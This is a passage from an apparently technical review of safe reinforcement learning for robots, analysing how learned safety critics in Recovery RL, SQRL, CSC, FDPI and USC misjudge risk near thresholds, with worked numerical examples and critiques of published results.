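Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each simulated task with 10 random seeds. They compared Recovery RL with plain SAC and five safe learning methods, four of which used the same kind of critic and the same recordings. Those four use the estimated risk when training the task policy, whereas Recovery RL uses it only to decide when to hand control to the recovery policy. The comparison therefore mostly tests how to use a critic and provides little evidence about the critic's accuracy.

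The comparison uses a simplified version of SQRL that has the filter and the risk penalty but learns from Recovery RL's recordings and skips SQRL's own pre-training. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε for Recovery RL first, then gave the other methods the same values. This kept the critics comparable but may have favoured Recovery RL.

They scored each method by the ratio:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

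By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. Both versions clearly beat the other methods in the navigation tasks and the Image Maze, but only the planning version did in the two Object Extraction tasks. The other methods often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL, but with many more violations. Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best competitor in the task with the moving obstacle.

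The figure of 2 to 20 is not a failure probability. Consider three agents that each run for 1,000 episodes:

| | Successes | Violations | Ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 799 | 9 | 80 | 0.9% |
| Agent B | 799 | 99 | 8 | 9.9% |
| Agent C | 79 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

A scores ten times higher than B, but it ties with C, which has no violations but rarely succeeds. The ratio is unstable when violations are rare, because one violation would cut C's score from 80 to 40. In an earlier preprint with three seeds per task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported a range of 2 to 80.

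The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, and the policies saw only a camera image of 48 × 64 pixels. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran Recovery RL three times and compared it with plain SAC and one method that penalises estimated risk. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the better competitor. (The preprint's figure of 12 comes from a different task, in which the arm had to avoid an invisible zone.)

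On this robot, even the failure signal was an estimate. A neural network predicted from the motor currents and joint positions whether the arm had hit something. If it missed a collision, that collision would be labeled safe in the critic's training data.

Three runs are too few to estimate a small failure probability, but with similar critics and the same recordings, handing control to a separate policy usually gave more successes per violation than training one policy to balance reward and risk.

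### Removing parts of the method

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the Object Extraction task. Without pre-training on the recordings, the agent did much worse. Performance stayed good when they cut the recordings from 20,000 steps to 1,000, but dropped sharply with fewer. If the 1,000 steps had the same share of violations as the full set, they contained only about 18 violations.

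Stopping the online updates of the critic and the recovery policy did much less harm than skipping pre-training. The task policy kept changing while the critic stayed fixed, so the critic could not have been exact for every policy the agent executed. The method still worked fairly well, so in this task the critic probably only needed to roughly separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

For a fixed γ, Recovery RL had relatively few violations over a range of values of the threshold ε. This also suggests that few actions had risks between those thresholds, since otherwise the number of violations would probably depend more strongly on ε.

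### Violations during recovery

For each task, the supplement gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active. The table below covers the Maze, the camera-based tasks and the two lifting tasks, with standard errors:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| Object Extraction | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.06 |
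| Image Maze | 0.72 ± 0.16 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| Surgical robot | 0 | not run |

In nearly every Object Extraction violation, a block toppled even though the critic had rejected the task policy's proposed action. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active when a violation happened, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there.

These shares don't cleanly separate the recovery policy's failures from the critic's, because Thananjeyan and colleagues state that they count late detection as a recovery error. If the critic first rejects an action when the block is already falling, the recovery policy is active when the violation occurs but can't prevent it. The 95% could therefore consist mostly of late warnings, mostly of failed escapes from states where escape was still possible, or of any mixture of the two. In the Maze, the low discount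 could delay the warning even if the critic were exact.

Violations outside recovery are also ambiguous. The filter is designed to accept some risk, so an accepted action can lead to a violation even when the critic is accurate. With the model-free settings for the moving obstacle, a filter with an exact critic would accept an action with a 41% chance of an immediate collision if it carried no later risk (0.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.35). The recovery policy may also steer the agent to a bad position and return control just before the violation.

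Finally, the share of violations that occur during recovery doesn't show how many violations there were. Suppose the model-free version had 100 violations with the moving obstacle, 55 during recovery and 45 outside it. If planning reduced the 55 to 17 and left the 45 unchanged, the share would be 17/62 ≈ 0.27, as in the table. The lower share would then reflect a better recovery policy, with the critic no worse.

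The preprint's shares for two of the tasks are very different from those in the final version. With the moving obstacle, the preprint reports 0.94 for model-free recovery and 0.83 for planning, and in the Image Maze it reports 0.19 and 0.17. The final version reverses the diagnosis for most of these entries, although both versions use the same γ and ε. The move from three seeds to ten may explain part of the difference, but the preprint's standard error for the 0.94 was only 0.01, so something else may have changed too, such as the code or the way of counting. The high shares in Object Extraction and the Maze are more trustworthy because they appear in both versions.

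Thananjeyan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), repeats the final shares and concludes that in these cases Recovery RL predicted the violations but could not prevent them. Thananjeyan suggests that where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor. This would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to act. The number of steps between the handover and the violation would show whether it did, but the published table does not include it.

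One could separate the two kinds of fault by restarting the agent from the states in which the recovery policy took over. Daneshmand and colleagues did this for simulated walking robots, using a fixed recovery policy and a safe region defined by hand. The recovery policy brought the four-legged Ant back in 70 to 91% of cases and the other two robots in 97 to 100%. These figures come from one representative run per robot, but they measure the recovery policy separately from the rest of the system.

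Replays alone don't show whether a failed recovery was avoidable. In a simulator, one could also run a much stronger planner from each handover state, using the simulator itself to predict outcomes. If that planner fails too, the warning probably came too late. If it succeeds where the recovery policy failed, the failure was avoidable, though errors in the critic's risk estimates may still have contributed, because the recovery policy learned from them.

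### Whether planning compensates for critic error

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning gave better results in Object Extraction because the planner compensates for errors in the critic, which makes recovery more robust. Summing over several predicted states is a plausible mechanism, but the experiments do not isolate it.

The model-free and planning versions are hard to compare because they used different settings. In Object Extraction, the model-free version had γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, and the planning version had γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35. With the moving obstacle, γ was 0.85 for both, but ε was 0.35 for the model-free version and 0.25 for planning. The two versions therefore switched to the recovery policy at different times and learned from different critics. The model-free network may also have minimised the critic's value poorly, in which case planning would do better even with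 a perfect critic.

A direct test would give both versions the same fixed critic, threshold and handover states, then add errors of known size to the critic. If the hypothesis is right, planning's advantage should grow with the size of the errors. Random errors and consistent underestimates need separate tests, since summing over several states can average out only the random ones. It would also be useful to run the planner with no look-ahead, so that it minimises the critic's value for the current action alone. Any remaining advantage over the model-free network would come from a better search for actions, because this planner doesn't evaluate later states.

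*SEVI* (2026), which tests safety critics on real robots, uses the same trained recovery policy in every variant that has recovery, so that differences in the results come from the critic and the switching rule. A test of the planning hypothesis would instead need to fix the critic and switching rule and change only the recovery policy.

The closest published comparison favours a learned recovery policy over a planner. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks that involved pushing or hitting objects. Their recovery policy learned from 120 demonstrations of escapes from near-failure. When they replaced it with a planner, the number of episodes with failures rose from 879 to 2,023 in a task with a rolling ball, and by 11 to 17% in the other three. They suggest that the demonstrations contained escapes that are hard to find with a planner.

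This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Recovery RL's recovery policy had no such demonstrations and its planner minimises risk, whereas the planner in this comparison looked for the highest reward among sequences it predicted to be safe enough. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept their recovery policy but swapped their critic, which uses a learned model to predict the next few steps, for the kind used in Recovery RL. Failures rose by 92% in the rolling-ball task and by 14 to 32% in the others, so a good recovery policy did not make up for a weaker critic in these tasks.

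## How an error near the threshold becomes a violation

A violation under Recovery RL can come from a late warning or a failed escape, and a small error in the critic can cause either one. For the action filter, an error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05:

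| True risk | Correct decision | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | accept | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | accept | 16% |
| 0.09 | accept | 42% |
| 0.11 | reject | 42% |
| 0.15 | reject | 16% |
| 0.20 | reject | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | reject | 0.003% |

Accepting an action with a risk of 0.11 does little harm, since the filter would rightly accept one with a risk of 0.09. The harm is much greater where the true risk changes steeply. If a robot can still stop at one distance from an edge but not five centimetres closer, the risk jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within those five centimetres. If the critic places the jump slightly too close to the edge, the filter can accept an action that makes a fall almost certain.

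The table also describes only one test of one action. In practice, the agent tests many actions, acts on warnings that may come too late, and trains both of its policies against the same critic.

### Drawing again until an action passes

An action with a true risk of 0.2 passes the filter 2.3% of the time. CSC draws up to 100 candidates, and SQRL also draws several. If all 100 have a true risk of 0.2 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

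1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

On average, the lowest of 100 independent estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations too low. With a true risk of 0.2 for every action and a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate averages about 0.2 − 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, so the filter usually accepts an action even though all of them are too risky.

If every candidate is equally risky, it doesn't matter which one the robot takes, and the false pass only costs it the chance to do something else, such as brake. The choice matters when a few candidates are safe. Suppose 5% of the policy's proposals have a true risk of 0.05 and the rest have a risk of 0.2. A safe proposal passes with probability 0.84 and a risky one with probability 0.023. If the robot takes the first action that passes, the chance that it is a risky one is:

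0.95 × 0.023 / (0.95 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 0.84) ≈ 0.34

If only 1% of the proposals are safe, this rises to 73%. Taking the lowest of 100 estimates, as CSC does, picks a risky action less often: about 2% of the time if five candidates are safe, and about 32% if only one is. Under both rules, the filter is least reliable in states where safe actions are rare.

In practice, the errors are correlated. A neural network gives similar estimates to similar actions, so if it underestimates the risk of one, it probably underestimates the risk of the others too. With the same standard deviation, the chance that any of 100 risky candidates passes falls from 90% with independent errors to 38% at a correlation of 0.5, about 10% at 0.9, and 2.3% at 1, the same as for a single candidate. But at a correlation of 1, if one candidate passes, all 100 do, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake.

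The chance that an error lets a risky action through also grows with the number of steps. Recovery RL tests only one proposed action per step, but if the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.2 at each of 30 steps, and the critic's errors are independent, at least one of these actions passes in half of the episodes.

### A warning after the point of no return

Suppose a robot drives straight towards an edge at v = 2 m/s and can brake at up to b = 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

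v² / (2b) = 4 / 4 = 1 m

The filter checks an action every 0.1 seconds, and the robot covers 0.2 metres in that time. The robot can therefore keep its speed for one more step only if it is at least 1.2 metres from the edge.

Now suppose the critic puts this boundary at 1.15 metres. At 1.17 metres, the filter lets the robot keep driving. At the next check the robot is 0.97 metres from the edge and needs 1 metre to stop. The critic now rejects driving on, and the robot brakes as hard as it can, but it reaches the edge at a speed of:

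√(v² − 2b × 0.97) = √0.12 ≈ 0.35 m/s

A 4% error in the boundary's position was enough to make the robot fall. The recovery policy acted correctly, but it was in control at the time, so Thananjeyan and colleagues would count the fall as a violation during recovery.

An error in speed has a larger effect, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2.2 m/s, the robot has to start braking 1.43 metres from the edge. A critic that still uses the boundary for 2 m/s is 23 centimetres late, although the speed differs by only 10%.

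SQRL's default discount would delay the warning even with an exact critic. The robot goes over the edge in the tenth step after the wrong decision, and the discount reduces the value of a certain failure that far ahead to only about 0.03.

Neural networks also tend to blur the boundary between recoverable and doomed states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* describes this problem in a critic that predicts how many steps the safety policy needs to reach a safe zone. That number is infinite in doomed states, from which the policy cannot reach the zone. A network is a continuous function and cannot jump from finite to infinite values, so it predicts finite numbers for some doomed states too. The researchers therefore added a second critic, which learns from a measure of how close the agent is to failure.

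Even with both critics, all the mistakes in their cart-pole task happened while the safety policy was active, and they conclude that the switch to it came too late. In a typical failure, the critic's networks gave sharply different estimates just before the mistake. This suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states, so a weak recovery may also have contributed. The number of mistakes depended heavily on which pre-trained safety policy was used. One had no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst had more than 25.

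A critic can also warn too late because its estimates stay flat until just before failure. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied critics that learn from labels of "safe" or "failed". In a simulated car task, they computed the safety values on a grid with a perfect model, using a classifier to recognise failures. The values were similarly high for all the actions they sampled, which gave the filter almost no basis for choosing between them until the last moment.

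Training the classifier with a penalty on steep changes reduced its output's largest change in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17, while its F1 score, a combined measure of false positives and false negatives, stayed about the same (0.991 against 0.981). Two classifiers can thus recognise failures about equally well but differ greatly in how gradually their output falls as the car approaches one.

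### A recovery policy that learns the critic's mistakes

Training pushes the recovery policy towards the actions with the lowest estimated risk. This is like choosing among 100 candidates, but from a much larger set. The lowest of 10,000 independent estimates is about 3.9 standard deviations too low, which would make an action with a true risk of 0.2 look almost perfectly safe. A real network's errors are far less independent, so the effect is weaker, but the policy still moves towards regions where the critic underestimates the risk.

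Suppose the robot on the ledge can recover by braking, with a true risk of 0.05, or by swerving along the edge, with a true risk of 0.60. The critic estimates a risk of 0.08 for braking but only 0.03 for swerving, because it was trained on few swerves. The recovery policy therefore learns to swerve. When the filter correctly rejects a task action with a risk of 0.30, the robot swerves instead, which is twice as risky. Testing the recovery action against the threshold would not help, because the test would use the same estimate of 0.03.

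An independent check can keep a critic's error from causing a violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. Both filters used a learned critic and a learned fallback policy.

- The value-based filter trusted the critic's estimate.
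- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on either task. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Oh and colleagues attribute these violations to the network's approximation error. The fallback policy could evidently stop the car if it took over early enough, so the main problem in these tasks was probably the decision to switch, rather than a recovery policy that had learned the critic's mistakes. The rollout check depends on a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly.

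A recovery policy can also fail when the critic is nearly correct. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested DeepReach, a method that trains a network to solve the equation for the best achievable safety. In an area 8.6 times the size of its 8 × 8 metre rooms, 99.3% of the states that DeepReach rated safe were safe, but DeepReach's own safety policy collided when it started from 13% of the states rated safe. Such a policy usually follows the slope of the learned values, and the slope can be wrong even where the values fall on the correct side of the threshold.

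### Reward draws the policy to the edge

The task policy learns to earn as much reward as the filter allows. Where riskier actions earn more, the best accepted action has an estimated risk close to the threshold. If the critic underestimates risk, the filter accepts some actions whose true risk is above the threshold, and the policy learns to favor the ones that earn the most reward.

Suppose five routes to the charging station have true risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the riskier routes are shorter. The policy takes the shortest route whose estimated risk is no higher than a threshold of 0.1. With an exact critic, it takes the route with a risk of 0.10. If the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the policy takes a route above the threshold 18% of the time. With ten routes at each level of risk, it does so 86% of the time. Having more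 routes makes it more likely that the critic will underestimate the risk of an unsafe one enough for it to pass, and reward training favours the riskiest route that passes because it is the shortest.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* shows how this pressure can make a fixed safety controller fail. The researchers trained an agent on a simulated 3.8-kilometre track and calculated safety values in advance from a simple car model that left out tyre slip. Whenever the value fell below a margin of 4.2 metres, the controller braked and steered towards the centre of the track. The untrained agent completed almost 80% of a lap with the controller, compared with about 5% without it, but drove at less than 10 km/h.

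The agent then learned to drive faster without triggering the controller, and it completed less of the lap as training went on. When the controller stepped in, full braking combined with steering made the car lose grip and spin. The simple model was adequate at low speed, but the agent had learned to drive faster to earn more reward, and the model was wrong at those speeds. With a margin of 3 metres, the agent completed little of the lap at the start and barely improved.

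With a critic and safety policy that kept learning during training, the agent completed 80% of the lap on average, compared with 49% with the fixed controller and its larger margin. The results varied widely between runs.

Reward can also lead the agent to actions that are missing from the critic's data. Nakamura and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. If a critic is trained only on the safety policy's behaviour, its data include few examples of grasping or lifting the bag, so its estimates are poor for the actions that complete the task. In a test where the arm was commanded to lift the bag unsafely, a filter using this kind of critic produced erratic movements and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. Training the critic on equal amounts of data from a task policy and the safety policy reduced violations.

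### Learned critics compared with known safe sets

In a few simple systems, researchers can calculate which states are safe and compare the results with the critic's estimates. The racing researchers did this with a simulated particle to test the learning rules of SQRL and CSC. The particle's position and acceleration must both stay between −1 and 1, so this is the braking problem again. A particle at position x moving right at speed v is safe only if v²/2 ≤ 1 − x, so at the centre it can go no faster than about 1.41.

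They trained small networks for 25,000 steps with five random seeds and tuned each rule's settings. SQRL's rule worked better with γ = 0.9 than with its usual 0.7. Its critic identified most of the safe region, but only with a well-chosen threshold. The theoretical threshold of 0 would reject many safe states, because a network's estimates are rarely exactly 0. A threshold of 0.1 would accept a state from which failure is certain in 22 steps.

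CSC's rule overestimated risk, as intended, but consistently ranked the states less accurately than SQRL's. It did best with the smallest penalty weight tested. A third rule, which learned the smallest future distance to the boundary, ranked the states almost perfectly, but it had an advantage. It received the distance at every step, while the other two received only a binary failure signal.

Several measurements from 2026 use larger systems. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car on a race track with five state variables. The paper computed the largest possible safe set on a grid and compared it with the safe sets from seven methods. It also used each method to filter a racing controller in 100 trials. Three of the methods in the table are control barrier functions (CBFs), which limit how fast the car may approach the boundary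 of the safe set.

| Method | False-safe rate | False-alarm rate | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained by reinforcement learning | 1.45% | 5.89% | 99% |
| The same, with inputs relative to the track | 0.22% | 5.76% | 100% |
| CBF learned by a neural network | 0% | 36.83% | 100% |
| CBF built from a backup controller | 2.35% | 7.22% | 73% |
| CBF derived by hand (backstepping) | 8.52% | 14.08% | 86% |

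The last two rows show that a lower false-safe rate does not guarantee fewer collisions. The CBF with the backup controller had about a quarter of the other method's false-safe rate but almost twice as many collisions. Wang and colleagues suspect that approximations in its filter caused the violations.

Critics can do much worse in larger systems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) used a test system with 40 state variables and a known solution. A critic trained by an existing reinforcement learning method rated 23% of the unsafe states and only 24% of the safe states as safe, so its ratings carried almost no information. With 80 variables, it rated 26% of the unsafe states and 21% of the safe states as safe. The new method from Feng and colleagues had a false-safe rate of 2.3% with 40 variables and made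 almost no false alarms. The poor results are for a competing method that they ran themselves, although they used its official code and tuned it.

A false-safe rate, the share of failing states that the critic had rated safe, also depends on which states the test includes. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues started two cars at opposite ends of a narrow passage, in states that were safe by construction. Their policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, and the critic had rated all 286 failing states safe, so the false-safe rate was 100%.

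Averages over the whole state space can also hide errors at the boundary. On a system with 40 variables, *Contract2Reach* (2026) found two-dimensional slices on which a competing method drew the boundary wrongly. These slices were such a tiny fraction of the space that the errors barely changed the overall false-safe rate. The competing method had a lower rate than Contract2Reach, although Contract2Reach preserved the boundary's shape far more often. A policy that seeks reward near the boundary would spend much of its time in the region where errors have little effect on such an average.

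Wang et al. and Feng et al. tested critics that learned from a measured margin to failure. SQRL, CSC and Recovery RL give their critics only a binary signal, so those critics could well have higher false-safe rates.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. In the earlier example with independent errors, this has the following effect:

| Threshold | Action with risk 0.2 passes in one draw | At least one of 100 passes | Filter rejects an action with risk 0.05 |
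|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 90% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.13% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 69% |

The designer has to divide the threshold by four to make 100 draws as safe as one draw was at the original threshold. The filter then rejects more than two thirds of the actions whose risk is only half the original threshold.

A lower threshold may also move the boundary very little. Suppose the critic's estimate in the braking example rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 centimetres. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the robot brake one centimetre earlier, but the critic's boundary was off by five centimetres. A margin measured in distance or speed would be more effective here.

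In the cart-pole task of *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, the safety policy took over when the estimated number of steps needed to reach the safe zone exceeded a limit. With a limit of 30 steps, no training run had a mistake, but the cart reached very few of its goals. The best compromise was to take over at 70 steps and hand back control only below 30. The agent reached about 70% of the goals this way, against 98% for an agent trained without any safeguard, partly because some goals lay close to the failure boundary. On a simulated drone, however, separate limits for taking over and handing back control made the behaviour much less stable and a single limit was safest, so a setting tuned on one system may fail on another.

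*AnySafe* (2025) notes that calibrating a learned safety value directly requires labels for which states are truly unsafe. Those labels must cover states where failure has not yet happened but is unavoidable, which are the hardest to recognise.

A safety margin sometimes reduces performance only slightly. In a second racing test, Wang and colleagues added a small buffer to one method's safe set. The share of trials without a collision rose from 98% to 100%, while the average number of gates the car passed fell only from 125.5 to 124.9. In their first test, the learned CBF with a false-alarm rate of 37% passed more gates than any other method, apparently because most of its false alarms were in states the car did not need to visit.

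The loss in performance also depends on what the robot does after the filter rejects an action. Without a filter, Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. A filter that switched to the safety policy prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials, so it succeeded no more often than it had without a filter. A filter that changed the proposed action only as much as necessary also prevented every spill, and the arm succeeded in 80% of trials.

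Oh and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the agent out of the largest possible safe set, can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In their circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned more than the agent without a filter. A stricter threshold therefore lowers reward through its false alarms, which a designer can reduce only by making the critic more accurate or by checking its outputs in some other way.

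## Later critics and independent comparisons

Later work tried to make the critic more accurate. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe an obstacle they call the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations, which makes the critic's estimates worse, and the policy that relies on those estimates then becomes less safe again.

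### The safety paradox

Their critic estimates the same discounted risk as SQRL's, F = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the first failure. Theorem 1 considers a simple estimate F̂, which averages γ^N over K independent runs from the same state:

E|F̂ − F| / F ≤ |ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. By Theorem 2, σ is at least as large for a safer policy, meaning one less likely to move closer to failure at each step. A safer policy also takes longer to fail, so μ grows too, and both changes raise the bound.

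Suppose a robot starts ten steps from an edge. It moves one step towards the edge with probability p and otherwise one step away, and it starts again after each fall. With K = 100 and γ = 0.97, the discount in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the numbers are:

| p | Share of steps that end in a fall | Mean steps to a fall | Standard deviation | Typical relative error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
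| 0.9 | 8% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 20 | 7.7 | 2.1% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 50 | 35 | 6.1% | 520% |

The typical (root-mean-square) error does rise as the robot becomes safer, though far more slowly than the bound. The bound is loose because its second term stays the same however many runs the estimate uses. (Yang and colleagues use the same random walk in an appendix, but their variance is ten times too large for this case, because they multiply by the square of the number of stages. The table uses the corrected variance.)

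The theorems cover fewer states than the name "paradox" suggests. Theorem 1 requires a finite μ, so every run from the state must eventually end in failure. If the robot falls in 10% of runs and parks safely in the rest, N is infinite in the safe runs and the theorem does not apply. Theorem 2 requires the agent to move closer to failure with probability at least 0.5 at each step, so it describes policies that drift towards failure. It also assumes that the agent cannot skip intermediate distances, and that the time for the first stage of the approach is only weakly correlated with the time for the rest. The argument that extends the results from averaged runs to the critic's recursion is informal.

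For a robot that usually stays safe, an ordinary sampling calculation is more informative. If the robot falls with probability q, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a relative error of √((1 − q)/(1000q)). As q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the relative error rises from 9.5% to 100%, but the absolute error falls from about 0.01 to 0.001. An action filter with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute error, so rare failures don't make it misjudge the safe actions that the robot keeps taking. The larger problem is actions that the policy has stopped taking. Their true risk may still be 0.6, but the critic gets no new examples of them, and training on other actions can lower its estimate.

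### A second policy that seeks violations

Ju and colleagues store old violations and replay them more often. Yang and colleagues consider this remedy too weak when violations are very rare. Their method, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to fail as often as possible while staying close to the ordinary one.

The second policy becomes active when the critic estimates a risk of at most 0.1 for more than 95% of recent steps. It then collects half of the new samples in place of the ordinary policy, so the total number of samples stays the same.

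Data from a policy trained to fail would misrepresent the ordinary policy, so FDPI weights each sample by how likely the ordinary policy was to take the same actions, relative to the failure-seeking policy. These weights can shrink quickly. If the ordinary policy is half as likely to take each action, a sample after ten steps has a weight of 1/1,024 and contributes almost nothing. FDPI therefore limits the KL divergence between the two policies.

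Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five seeds each. They measured cost as the number of steps per episode that violate the constraint. Averaged over all tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of nine methods and nearly the highest reward. The comparison with the same algorithm without the second policy is the most useful one. These are average costs over the last 10% of training:

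| Task | Without the second policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot drives to a goal past hazards | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Point robot pushes a box | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 |
| One-legged hopper with a speed limit | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The direction of the results is consistent, but the spread across five seeds is larger than the mean on the pushing and hopping tasks. FDPI was also not the best on every task. On the pushing task, a method that subtracts a penalty for violations had a cost of 0.38.

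More important for the paradox, they compared the critic's values with the true discounted outcomes for 100,000 states on four tasks, a check missing from the SQRL experiments. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were much more spread out without it. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples on nearly every task. Adding it made that share about ten times higher on most tasks.

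More violations help only if they resemble what the ordinary policy might do. When Yang and colleagues doubled the KL limit, the average cost on eight tasks rose twentyfold, to 6% of the cost of an agent trained without safety constraints.

The remedy gives up safety during training. For the same number of samples, the share of violations is about ten times as high, which is acceptable only where failure does no harm. Yang and colleagues say they designed FDPI for a simulator and care about the final policy. For training on a real machine, they suggest adding methods that learn a model of the environment and permit violations only inside the model.

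SQRL's pre-training phase would be a natural place for such a policy, since falls are tolerable there. But the deliberate falls have to stop once the robot starts its new task. If the critic keeps learning after that, it will again have few or no new violations to learn from.

### Overestimating only where data are thin

CSC guards against underestimated risk with a penalty that can also raise the estimates of harmless actions. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, proposed the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which applies the penalty mainly where the critic is uncertain. Each sample gets an uncertainty score, u, which is high if the critic's output depends on network weights that the other samples in the batch barely constrain. The weight of the penalty is then:

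log(1 + u) × 2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average, or × 1 otherwise

USC also smooths the critic in regions with little data by moving the estimates for the most uncertain samples towards a weighted average of costs at nearby points. This smoothing could do harm at the edge of a drop, where the true risk jumps within a few centimetres and the average of the neighbours is wrong on both sides.

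Minimising the penalty as printed lowers the estimated cost of randomly drawn actions and raises that of recorded ones, the opposite of what CSC's penalty does. The sign may be a misprint, because Bethell and colleagues describe the effect as extra caution about the alternatives to recorded actions.

Their one theorem compares the size of the penalty when the alternative actions come from a uniform distribution with its size when they come from the policy. It assumes that the policy picks costly actions less often than chance, and it does not bound failures. The final inequality also subtracts log m, where m is the number of sampled actions. If m equals the batch size of 64, log m is about 4.2, and the result is informative only if the critic rates the costly actions more than 4.2 standard deviations above its lowest possible estimate. Even when the inequality holds, a large penalty does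 not make the critic accurate.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks with five runs each. The costs here are graded, and each task has a budget. All the methods in this table build on DDPG, a standard learning algorithm:

| Task (budget) | DDPG alone | Plain safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
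| CarButton1 (5) | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations. According to the shorter conference version by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), the reduction of nearly 40% is for CarButton1, relative to DDPG without any safety mechanism. Both older critics had slightly lower costs than USC in that task, but USC earned a higher reward, at 6.38 against 5.48 for the conservative critic and 5.12 for the plain one.

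The other headline figure is an 83% reduction in gradient error, the mismatch between the slopes of the estimated and true costs. It comes from CarGoal2 alone, where the error was 0.58 with the plain critic and 0.10 with USC. The conservative critic's error was much higher, at 1.95. This supports the criticism that uniform overestimation blurs the boundary of a hazard, which matters for any policy that learns by following the critic's slope.

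Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported no run without the conservative penalty, so the CSC experiments did not isolate its effect. In the table, the conservative critic had a lower average cost than the plain one on two tasks and a higher average cost on four. This is evidence against the penalty as a general improvement. It does not refute CSC's original results, because Bethell and colleagues tested the critic inside a DDPG agent with graded costs, not the full CSC method with its binary failure signal and strict limit on policy updates.

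After training, each agent ran ten more times per task. USC completed every run on the five tasks with a goal, while the conservative critic completed 70% on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2. The plain critic had zero cost on CarButton2 because it never pressed the button. USC went far over budget in some of these tests, averaging a cost of 20.3 on CarGoal2 against a budget of 5.

On CarGoal1 the final costs were 0.70 ± 2.10 for USC and 2.00 ± 6.00 for the conservative critic. If the second number is a standard deviation, each agent must have had nine runs with no cost and one run with a cost, which was 7 for USC and 20 for the conservative critic. The apparent threefold improvement would then depend on a single run of each agent.

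### Critics of the safest policy

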